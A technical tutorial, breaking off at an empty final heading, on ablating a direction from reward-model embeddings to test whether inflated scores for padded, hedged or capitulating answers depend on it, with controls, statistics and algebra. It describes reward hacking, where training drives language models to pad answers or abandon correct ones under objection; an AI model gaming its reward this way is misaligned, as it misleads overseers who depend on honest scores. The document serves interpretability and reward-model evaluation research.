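# Removing a Direction from an Embedding to Test Whether a Hacked Score Depends on It

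## What the test asks and the ideas it needs

Many computer systems score a text or an image by converting it into a long list of numbers and computing the score from that list. The score can be too high because some feature of the input raises it without making the text or image any better. To test whether the excess depends on a particular direction in the space of these lists, a researcher can subtract the part of each list that lies along that direction and compute the scores again. If the excess disappears, that is evidence that the score depended on the direction.

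In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to reward models, networks that read a question and an answer and return one number for how good the answer is. For each of a set of school-level maths problems, they generated a short correct answer, a padded version of it and a wrong answer. The short answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. An older reward model, built on a language model called DeBERTa, ranked the short correct answer above the wrong one only about half the time, but it usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Both versions were equally correct, so the extra reward came from the extra words. The researchers suspected that one direction inside the model represented length, and when they removed it, the padded answers' advantage shrank.

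A scorer is any model that assigns a number to an input, such as a reward model or a predictor of image quality. Its embedding h is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that represents the input just before scoring. In the simplest design, a reward head then computes w·h plus a constant, where w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight in w. An exploit is a feature of the input that raises the score without raising the quality the score should measure. In this example, the exploit is padding. The hacked score is the score of an input with the exploit, and the clean score is the score of a matched input without it. The score gap is the mean hacked score minus the mean clean score.

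The definition includes the word "matched" because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a scorer that rewards it for being better is not at fault. Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed for this reason. They allowed a reward model's scores to depend on length, as long as length alone did not decide between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Why a wrong score does damage

Developers train language models on these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The reward is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large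 Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure in reward models to hard optimisation, which drives the language model towards unusual outputs that the reward model's training data hardly covered. The scores of those outputs depend mostly on surface marks of quality. Padding is easier to produce than better reasoning, so training leads the model to pad its answers. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of many candidate answers and to filter training data, so errors in the reward model affect both.

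OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward signal used in training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of the word, and a feedback loop in training spread this language to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

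### Directions, and the assumption behind them

An embedding of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. For any question, we can draw an arrow from the embedding of a short answer to the embedding of a padded one. If the arrows for many questions point roughly the same way, a single vector v of length 1 can serve as an axis of padding. An answer with embedding h has the coordinate v·h on this axis, which is larger the more padded the answer is. A direction here means an axis along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is to subtract the average clean embedding from the average hacked embedding and scale the result to length 1.

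Padding may not have its own direction in the embedding. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) links the hypothesis's appeal to early word embeddings, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature this way, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores the position of a word in nested layers, like an onion. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows for features that have no direction.

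Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. An example from their survey shows how much the result depends on the choice of feature. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal states of a network that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

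For a hacked score, the test therefore assumes only that the exploit moves embeddings along one line in this scorer, at this layer, on inputs like these. This assumption can be false even when the score depends on the exploit. Fein and colleagues could reduce the effect of length using one direction, but they could not reduce the effect of agreeing with the user without also losing agreement that was deserved. A classifier that perfectly separates hacked from clean inputs does not show that the assumption holds, because, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out, two groups can be linearly separable without any consistent direction that leads from one to the other.

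### Removing the direction

To ablate a direction, or project it out, the researcher replaces every embedding h by

h − (v·h)v

If v has length 1, the dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying v by that number gives the part of h along v, and subtracting this part from h leaves only the part at right angles to v, unchanged.

Here is an example in two dimensions. Let the direction to remove be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the reward head be w = (2, 1) with no constant, so the score is twice the embedding's first number plus its second. The short answer has the embedding (7, 1) and the padded answer has (17, 6). For the padded answer, v·h = 0.6 × 17 + 0.8 × 6 = 15, so the part along v is 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12), and subtracting it leaves (8, −6).

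| | Embedding | Score | v·h | After ablation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | (7, 1) | 15 | 5 | (4, −3) | 5 |
| Padded answer | (17, 6) | 40 | 15 | (8, −6) | 10 |
| Score gap | | 25 | | | 5 |

The gap falls from 25 to 5, a reduction of 80 per cent. The short answer also lost points, because its embedding had a component along v too. A researcher who rescored only the padded answer would compare its new score of 10 with the short answer's old score of 15 and wrongly conclude that the padding advantage had reversed. Both groups therefore go through the same ablation.

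The edit h − α(v·h)v has an adjustable removal strength α. Setting α = 1 removes the component along v. Setting α = 2 reverses the component's sign, and in the example the padded answer then scores 15 points below the short one.

The formula uses v in two ways. The dot product uses it to measure how much padding there is, and the subtraction moves the embedding along it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different mathematical objects, though computers store them in the same format. Under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a vector w that measures a property of h must become A⁻ᵀw to keep giving the same reading. Projection assumes that one vector works for both jobs, but a vector that is good for one need not be good for the other.

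### Predicting, depending, being the mechanism

If removing the direction closes the gap, a report may claim that the direction predicts padding, that the score depends on the direction, or that padding raises the score through the direction. These claims need different evidence, and authors often conflate them.

The direction v predicts padding if v·h is reliably higher for padded answers, which we can check by observation alone. This can be true even when the score doesn't depend on v. If we keep the embeddings and v from the example but change the reward head to w = (4, −3), the short answer scores 25 and the padded one 50. Ablation leaves both scores unchanged because this w is at right angles to v. The coordinate along v still separates padded answers from short ones without error, but it contributes nothing to the gap between their scores. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports something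 similar in language models. A cue in the prompt changed the model's decision, and information about the cue was easy to recover from the model's internal states, but in the main analysis of three models no causal test gave a result that survived its control.

Ablation can show that a score depends on a component, because the researcher changes the component and watches the score. The finding is established only for the inputs and the edit tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. Changing the internal state at some layer can establish that interventions there alter refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers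 and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Much of this comes from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which sound causal even when the experiment did not test causation.

A mechanism claim adds that the scorer itself computes something like length, represents it along this axis, and uses that representation to compute the score. Ablation is poorly suited to proving this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that an ablation study tries to determine whether a model uses a concept, but does not characterise how.

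*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a model can depend on a component that does not control the behaviour it seems to control. Quirke studied attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, in a language model doing arithmetic with clock times. Switching off five selected heads damaged performance on this arithmetic far more than on any other task. The leading head seemed to represent which operation to perform, since restoring its original activity at the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying activity from another subtraction prompt, as a control, raised it by 1.338. The model depended on the head for general context from the prompt, but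 the head's activity did not specifically make the model add.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the lesion study

Ablation tests necessity, or whether the effect disappears when the direction is removed. Adding the direction to clean inputs tests sufficiency, or whether the effect then appears. In the first example, the padded answer had 10 more units along v than the short one. Adding 10v to the short answer gives (13, 9) and raises its score to 35, which closes 20 points of the 25-point gap with the padded answer. Ablation also accounted for 20 points. With a linear reward head, the two experiments must agree when they shift the embeddings by the same amount, so they provide separate evidence only if nonlinear layers lie between the edit and the score.

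When removing a feature and adding it are separate tests, each has its own weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a feature may be necessary on the tested inputs but not on others, where another feature compensates for it, and that adding a feature can bypass the computation that normally produces it. Either edit can also move the embedding somewhere no real input would put it, and the network's response there may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

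Neuroscientists have reasoned like this for much longer in lesion studies, where they infer what a brain region does from what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgery removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. A stronger design is the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but not B, while damage to another area impairs B but not A. For a scorer, this would require one direction whose removal closes the padding gap without affecting the ranking of right over wrong answers, and another whose removal disrupts that ranking without affecting the gap.

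"The direction is necessary for the excess" means that removing the direction is enough to abolish the excess. Other edits might abolish it too. Similarly, damage to a region can be sufficient to cause a deficit without being necessary for it, since other damage may cause the same deficit.

In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) prefer to call a brain region "critical" for a function rather than "necessary", partly because patients can recover over time and different people can perform the same function with different sets of regions. They also note that because strokes follow the blood vessels, they regularly destroy unrelated tissue along with the tissue whose loss causes a symptom. Ablating a direction has the same problem. If padded answers also tend to be politer, a direction fitted to the difference between padded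 and unpadded answers will contain some politeness, and ablating it removes politeness along with padding.

Removing a direction from an embedding avoids other difficulties of the lesion study. A researcher can remove exactly the same direction from every embedding and undo the removal afterwards, and the scorer does not adapt over time as an injured brain can. Local brain damage also often changes activity in distant regions, but a reward head that reads the edited embedding directly has no intermediate parts that could react.

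Cutting one thing at a time can mislead in any nonlinear network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then disabled its parts singly and in combination. Disabling neuron 0 and all its connections barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. When they averaged over many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron in the network. They also found pairs of lesions in which the second restored performance that the first had disrupted. Removing one direction from an embedding could mislead in a related way if the scorer has nonlinear layers after the edit. If either of two directions is enough for the scorer to detect padding, removing only one leaves the score gap, and removing both closes it.

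## How the test is carried out, step by step

### Origins in nullspace projection and amnesic probing

The procedure began as a way to delete information from word vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove gender from the vectors so that a system using them in hiring, for example, could not take gender into account. Earlier methods subtracted directions that researchers chose by hand, such as the one from "she" to "he". Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, learns the directions from labelled examples.

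INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. If the property has two values, the classifier computes w·h for some weight vector w and compares the result with a threshold, so only the component of h along w affects its prediction. INLP then projects h onto the null space of w, which is the set of all vectors at right angles to w. This deletes the component along w, just as ablation does with v equal to w scaled to length 1. The classifier now makes the same prediction for every input. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors may still predict the property from another direction, so INLP keeps training classifiers and removing their directions until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the most common label.

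Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, about chance. A small neural network could still separate the words with 85 per cent accuracy, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten learned directions with ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man". Removing the learned directions cut linear accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing the hand-picked ones cut it only to 80.7 per cent, so much of the information about gender lay along directions that people had not picked. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a method close to the single-direction test and reports that one projection along the difference between the group means protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

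Researchers train classifiers, called probes, to find out what information a model's internal vectors contain. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the information with INLP, run the rest of the model and measure whether its behaviour changes.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. A probe for coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was 92 per cent accurate, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent.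 Removing 264 random directions, the same number, cut it only to 89.7 per cent. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property reduced word prediction accuracy.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, recommend measuring a behaviour that the model cannot get right without information about the property. They tested whether BERT chose the verb form that matched the subject, such as "goes" or "go", which requires information about whether the subject is singular.

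In the test of a hacked score, the property is the exploit and the behaviour is the score. The researcher usually removes one direction, while amnesic probing may remove hundreds, so the score may still depend on the exploit even if the gap remains after the removal.

### Building matched inputs

The first step is to write pairs of inputs that differ in the exploit and as little else as possible. To test hedging, Fein and colleagues paired "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", keeping the question and X the same. The hedged version is also longer, so a direction fitted to these pairs may partly reflect length.

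Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, explain why cases should be matched within a question. They studied chat models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and they looked for a direction that separates the cases where a model abandoned its answer from those where it kept it. Models abandon their answers more often on some questions than on others, so a direction fitted to unmatched cases could separate hard questions from easy ones instead. They therefore computed the difference between the two outcomes only within questions that had produced both.

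They also wrote five wordings of each kind of objection. In their earlier work they had used a single sentence for each kind, and an effect they found in one small model turned out to depend on the wording. A researcher who pads every answer with the same instruction runs the same risk, because the direction may represent only one style of padding.

### Estimating the direction

The most common estimate of the direction is the difference of means, which is the difference between the average hacked embedding and the average clean embedding. Fein and colleagues computed it from the final-layer vector at the last token of each answer. When every hacked input has exactly one clean partner, the difference of means equals the average difference within pairs.

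Another method is to train a linear classifier to tell hacked from clean inputs and use its weight vector as the direction. The two methods give similar directions when the groups are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of four comparisons and 0.80 in the fourth, where the groups overlapped more.

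The difference of means and the best linear classifier can give different directions, as a small example shows. Suppose padding raises the first coordinate of an embedding by 1 and leaves the second alone, and both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting half the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. This makes the classifier better at recognising padding, but its direction includes a coordinate that padding doesn't change. Ablating that direction would alter the second coordinate, and the average padded and short embeddings would still differ afterwards. The difference of means is the more natural choice if the aim is to remove what padding adds to the embedding.

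The third method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for editing language models, offers two versions. The first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members and applies PCA to the resulting points. The second applies PCA to the differences within pairs. PCA software often subtracts the overall average first, which in the second version can remove the shift that all the pairs share and leave an axis along which they disagree. The first version avoids this problem because each pair's two points are mirror images around zero, so the overall average is already zero.

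PCA does not determine which end of the axis is "more padded". *EasySteer* settles this by checking on which side the positive examples fall on average. The sign makes no difference to ablation, because projecting out v or −v removes the same component, but it matters when the researcher adds the direction.

### Choosing the layer

If the score is w·h plus a constant, the obvious place to edit is the embedding h, just before the reward head. Fein and colleagues edited it there, so no later layer could compensate for the change.

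Later layers can recompute a property that was removed at an early layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. After removal from a layer in the second half, the loss was 17 to 46 points. A small effect from an early removal can therefore mean that later layers recomputed the property. To prevent this, some researchers remove the direction everywhere. Aamir and Bin Adil projected it out three times in every layer so that no part of the model could restore it.

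Trying many layers and reporting only the best is misleading, because the largest of thirty noisy measurements will look impressive even if no direction has any effect. The researcher can choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the effect on another, or correct for having tried many layers. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned up to 1,920 attention heads in one model. For comparison, they shuffled the labels, ran the entire scan again, kept the largest value from any head, and repeated this 200 times. They counted a head only if its value exceeded 95 per cent of those maxima.

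### Removing the component

The basic edit, h − (v·h)v, sets the coordinate along v to zero, which may be an unusual value. For example, if ordinary short answers average 5 on the padding axis, an answer at 0 may be unlike anything the scorer has processed. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that last-layer states in language models cluster far from the origin, which makes zero a poor reference point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the projected vector is not guaranteed to land in a meaningful part of the space.

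The alternative is to move every input to the clean average:

h − (v·h − c)v, where c is the mean of v·h over the clean inputs.

In the worked example from the previous section, the short answer had the coordinate 5 and the padded one 15, so c = 5. The padded embedding (17, 6) loses 10 units along v and becomes (11, −2), with a score of 20. The short answer stays at (7, 1), with a score of 15. Projecting to zero gave scores of 10 and 5, so the gap is 5 either way. With a linear reward head, changing c shifts every score by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. The choice of c still affects how far ordinary scores move, which matters if they are compared with a fixed cut-off. In a nonlinear scorer, it can also change the gap.

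### Rescoring and reporting

The hacked and clean inputs both go through the edited scorer, with the reward head unchanged. Retraining the head would instead test whether a new scorer could recover the exploit from what remains in the embedding. The original scores should come from the same program with the edit switched off, because Aamir and Bin Adil found that two programs running the same model disagreed often enough to distort the measurement of a small effect. Even switching to lower numerical precision changed about one in ten of their labels.

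The headline figure is the gap closed:

gap closed = 1 − (gap after ablation ÷ gap before ablation)

The gap closed is 80 per cent in the worked example. This figure becomes unstable when the original gap is small and exceeds 100 per cent when ablation reverses the advantage, so it should be reported with the gaps before and after ablation. An average can also hide what happened to individual pairs. Suppose two padded answers each had an advantage of 10 points, and ablation leaves one with an advantage of 10 and the other with a disadvantage of 10. The mean gap is now zero, so the gap closed is 100 per cent, even though ablation left the first answer's advantage unchanged and overcorrected the second. A list or plot of the change in each pair would show this.

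Any loss of performance on ordinary inputs must be measured separately, because an edit that made all scores equal would close any gap. Fein and colleagues therefore checked whether their edited reward models still ranked correct short answers above wrong ones and kept their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

All of these figures should come from a held-out test. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the error of "double dipping", which is choosing a feature of the data and then testing it on the same data. The error is severe here because embeddings have many coordinates. For example, if two groups of 50 inputs have no real difference between them, and their embeddings have 1,000 independent coordinates that each vary with a standard deviation of 1, the two averages will still lie about √(2 × 1,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.3 apart by chance. The groups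 will look separated by more than six standard deviations along the direction that joins their averages, but the separation will vanish on new inputs. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes the false separation smaller but does not remove it.

The researcher should split the data by question, because two versions of one question are not independent evidence. When data are scarce, the researcher can fit the direction on all questions but one, test it on that one, and repeat for every question, as Aamir and Bin Adil did to validate their directions. They estimated the uncertainty in their ablation results by resampling whole questions 2,000 times. A stricter split holds out entire kinds of input, for example by fitting the direction on maths and testing it on padded history answers.

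### The controls and the explanations they exclude

Even on held-out data, the gap might close because removing any direction at all lowers the padded scores. To rule this out, the researcher also ablates random directions and compares the results. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating a fitted sentiment direction throughout a model cut its preference for the right answer by 71 per cent, while ablating random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent.

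Random directions are weak controls, though. In a thousand dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for a thousandth of an embedding's squared length, so removing it is a far smaller edit than removing the direction under test. Matching the controls to the real edit addresses this. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) used fifty random subspaces for each model, matched by the size of the change they made. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which added directions to change a model's behaviour, matched controls by how much they disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts. For a scorer, the equivalent control would change the scores of ordinary inputs by as much as the real edit does.

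One random direction isn't enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random control, added at the two highest strengths, lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. If k out of N random controls do at least as well as the real direction, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is (k + 1)/(N + 1). The lowest possible estimate is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 controls and about 0.005 with 200.

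The fitting procedure may produce a direction that changes the output when ablated, even without a real contrast between hacked and clean examples. The researcher can test this by shuffling the "hacked" and "clean" labels, fitting a new direction in the same way and ablating it. *What Would Falsify It?* distinguishes this control from ablating a random direction that follows the typical spread of the model's internal states, which tests whether any such direction changes the output.

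Shuffling has a weakness when the data come in pairs. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so the shuffled direction is an average of the same differences with random signs. If padding shifted every embedding by exactly the same vector, this average would be a multiple of that vector. After scaling to length 1, the control would be the real direction or its opposite, and ablating it would close the gap just as well. The cleaner the exploit, the more the control resembles the real direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns of this overlap in directions made by randomising signs. Researchers should report the cosine similarity between each shuffled direction and the real one. If a control overlaps heavily with the real direction, its effect is only weak evidence against that direction.

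Shuffled labels contain no consistent contrast, so they can't show whether any real contrast between two groups of texts would have worked. To test this, the researcher fits a placebo direction in the usual way to a difference that should not matter, such as short answers about cooking versus short answers about sport. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, fitted placebo directions to eight splits of harmless prompts. These moved the model's output more than random directions did, though much less than the real direction. Comparing the real direction only with random ones would therefore have overstated how specific it was.

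Ablation might also lower a score by damaging the embedding in general. Adding the direction to clean inputs helps rule this out, since general damage wouldn't be expected to raise a score. The natural amount to add is the distance between the hacked and clean averages. This is the sufficiency test, so it adds evidence only when nonlinear layers follow the edit.

The last control restores what the ablation removed. Foo and Lee call it scalar rescue. They record each input's coordinate a = v·h, ablate, add av back and measure

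recovery = (restored − ablated) ÷ (original − ablated)

where each term is the model's output under that condition. A recovery near 1 means that the one number accounts for the loss, and a recovery near 0 means that the ablation did some other harm. The check had force in their experiment because they removed the component at every position in the prompt and rescaled the vectors, but restored a single number recorded at the last position. Recovery was 0.95, against 0.00 when they restored a random coordinate. If a scorer has one embedding and the edit involves no rescaling, adding av back returns the original embedding exactly. Recovery is then 1 for any direction that changes the score, and the control can only catch programming errors.

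Elazar and colleagues used a different kind of restoration to check whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. After the ablation, they gave BERT the correct part-of-speech labels as extra input and retrained its final layer. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse part of speech. For grammatical relations, where INLP had removed 738 directions, it reached only 74 per cent, so the removal had destroyed other information too. The retraining inflates these results somewhat, because the same extra input improved the model by three to four points even without ablation.

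When ablation does nothing, the researcher needs evidence that the method could have found an effect. Aamir and Bin Adil ran their fitting procedure on a contrast they knew was present, between conversations with and without an objection from the user, and it separated the two perfectly in all eight models. They also ablated a direction that had failed their validation test, to see whether the edit changed behaviour regardless of which direction it removed. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a direction that had passed reduced the rate of abandoning correct answers by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 8.3. Ablating the failed direction, in a smaller model, reduced the rate by 2.1 points, with an interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. Aamir and Bin Adil interpret this as no effect, but the two intervals overlap substantially, so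 the comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest that the effect depends on which direction is removed.

### A complete run on text embeddings

Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, ran a compact version of the test on models that turn sentences into embeddings. The attribute was state of mind, annotated on a scale from −5 for despair and self-blame to 5 for compassion and peace. Zhao treats the scale as a working hypothesis and does not claim that the models have such states. Because no exploit is involved, there is no score gap to close, and Zhao instead measures how well a regression can predict the annotated number from the embedding.

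Zhao fitted a linear regression from embeddings to annotations, scaled its weight vector to length 1 and projected that direction out of every embedding. A regression then predicted the annotations from the ablated embeddings. As a control, Zhao shuffled the annotations, fitted a direction to them and removed that direction instead. Zhao reported R², the share of the variance in the annotations that the predictions explain, averaged over 30 random splits into training and test sentences.

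| Embedding model | R² before | R² after removing the direction | R² after removing a shuffled-label direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| MPNet | 0.741 | 0.628 | 0.740 |
| MiniLM | 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.757 |

Removing the direction lowered R² for the Qwen model from 0.76 to 0.62. R² would have dropped to about zero if the embedding had represented the attribute along this direction alone, and would have stayed at 0.76 if the direction had added nothing to the rest of the embedding. The drop of 0.14 measures how much of the prediction depended on this direction and could not be recovered by the regression from the others. The remaining 0.62, about four-fifths of the original, came from the other directions. With a small neural network in place of the linear regression, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.61, so both kinds of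 predictor could use the remaining information.

The result depends on refitting the regression after the ablation. The direction was the regression's own weight vector, so the original regression would have given every ablated sentence the same prediction, and its R² would have collapsed whatever the embeddings contained. With refitting, Zhao's design measures how much information about the attribute survives. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) instead tests ablated language models with a sentiment classifier trained on their unaltered states. This measures how much an existing classifier depends on the direction, which is closer to the question about a hacked score.

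The shuffled-label control shows that deleting one arbitrary direction does no harm, but the comparison was not demanding, because shuffled-label directions carry much less of the embeddings' variance than the fitted direction. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025), a companion study of 636 sentences, measured these shares. The fitted direction accounted for 2.9 per cent of the variance in the Qwen model, while random directions averaged at most 0.26 per cent in any of the models. The control also does not identify what the fitted direction represents. A scale that runs from despair to peace also runs from negative to positive feeling, and a placebo direction fitted to ordinary sentiment, in film reviews for instance, would have shown how much of the drop came from that.

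The size of the drop is also less certain than the table suggests. In the companion study, which used the same Qwen model and formula, R² fell from 0.76 to 0.44. Neither paper explains the difference. Both runs support partial dependence, but the share that a single direction accounts for evidently varies with details of the procedure.

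## What the algebra of a linear scorer decides before any experiment

Without refitting, the result of Zhao's ablation would have been determined in advance. When the score is w·h plus a constant, algebra gives the exact effect of any ablation. It also shows that the most common form of the test, which ablates a difference-of-means direction and rescores the examples used to compute it, always removes the entire gap in mean score between the two groups.

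### How much an ablation changes a score

Ablation replaces h by h − (v·h)v. Putting the new embedding into the score gives

w·(h − (v·h)v) = w·h − (w·v)(v·h)

so the score changes by −(w·v)(v·h). The factor w·v depends only on the scorer and the direction, and gives the rise in the score for each unit of movement along v. The factor v·h is the input's coordinate on v. In the earlier example of padded answers, w was (2, 1) and v was (0.6, 0.8), so w·v = 2. The padded answer had the coordinate 15 and lost 30 points, while the short answer had the coordinate 5 and lost 10.

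The same formula gives the effect on the score gap. Let d be the average hacked embedding minus the average clean embedding, so that the gap is w·d. Ablating v lowers the gap by (w·v)(v·d), and dividing by the original gap gives

gap closed = (w·v)(v·d) ÷ (w·d) = cos(w, v) × cos(v, d) ÷ cos(w, d)

A researcher who has the head and the two average embeddings can therefore calculate the result from three angles, without rescoring any input. The ablation can close less than 0 or more than 100 per cent of the gap. Suppose the cosine between w and d is 0.24 and v lies halfway between them. Then cos(w, v) and cos(v, d) are both about 0.79, and the ablation closes 258 per cent of the gap, which turns a 10-point advantage for the hacked inputs into a disadvantage of about 16 points.

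### Editing the head is the same operation

We can group the terms of the new score differently:

w·h − (w·v)(v·h) = (w − (w·v)v)·h

The left side applies the original head to the ablated embedding, and the right side applies an edited head, w − (w·v)v, to the original embedding. The two give every input the same score. In the padding example, the edited head is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which gives the original padded embedding (17, 6) a score of 10, as the ablation did.

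Fein and colleagues projected the embedding, while Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited the head by subtracting αPw, where P is the matrix that projects onto the span of several directions. With the same directions and removal strength, the two methods give the same scores up to rounding, so agreement between them would not count as a replication.

Editing the head's weights can give the same scores as projecting the direction out of the embedding, so the embedding can keep all its information about padding. The two methods differ if something else uses the embedding, such as a second head that scores safety, because projection changes the input to both heads while editing one head leaves the other unchanged. They also differ if a nonlinear layer lies between the embedding and the score.

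The extreme case is ablating the head's own direction. If v is w scaled to length 1, then (w·v)v = w, and the edited head is zero. Every input then gets the same score, the constant. This closes 100 per cent of the gap for padding, flattery or any other exploit, but the scorer can no longer rank anything. For other directions, the edited head keeps a fraction √(1 − cos²(w, v)) of its length, which is 97 per cent when the cosine is 0.24 and 44 per cent when it is 0.9. A direction that overlaps heavily with w can close many different gaps because ablating it removes most of w.

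### The difference of means always closes the fitted gap

Now let v be the difference-of-means direction, d scaled to length 1, and rescore the same examples that gave d. Projection is linear, so the average of the ablated hacked embeddings is the ablation of their average, and the same holds for the clean ones. The new difference between the averages is

d − (v·d)v = d − |d|v = 0

where |d| is the length of d. The two groups now have the same average embedding. Any linear head therefore gives them the same average score, and the gap is zero.

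The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the exploit, the scorer or its training. If a researcher split a set of answers by whether the question has an even number of letters and found a small difference in average score, ablating the difference of means would close the whole gap. Even if padding moved each embedding a different way, so that the exploit had no direction of its own, the average movement would still be a vector, and removing it would close the average gap.

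*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* uses the difference of means because projecting it out makes the group averages coincide. *LEACE* (2023) proves that every linear predictor has the same average in all groups if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. *LEACE* aimed to hide a property such as gender, and this guarantee is useful for that purpose. In a test of whether a score depends on a direction, however, it determines the result in advance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about privacy audits. A linear classifier trained on the same data used to fit the erasure performs at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new data.

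A sufficiency test with the same direction has the same fault. Adding d to any clean embedding raises its score by w·d, the whole gap. EleutherAI, a research group, proved that any linear predictor that beats a constant guess at telling two groups apart must have a positive dot product with the difference between their means. Adding that difference therefore raises the score from every such predictor, including predictors that depend on something merely correlated with the property.

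Ablating a classifier's weight vector gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, padding shifted embeddings by (1, 0), and the best linear classifier had weights proportional to (1, −0.5). Ablating that direction leaves a difference of (0.2, 0.4) between the average padded and unpadded embeddings. A head w = (1, 0) would keep a fifth of its gap, and a head w = (0, 1), which had no gap before, would now have one of 0.4. Because one projection can leave such a difference, Ravfogel and colleagues repeat it.

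### A worked example

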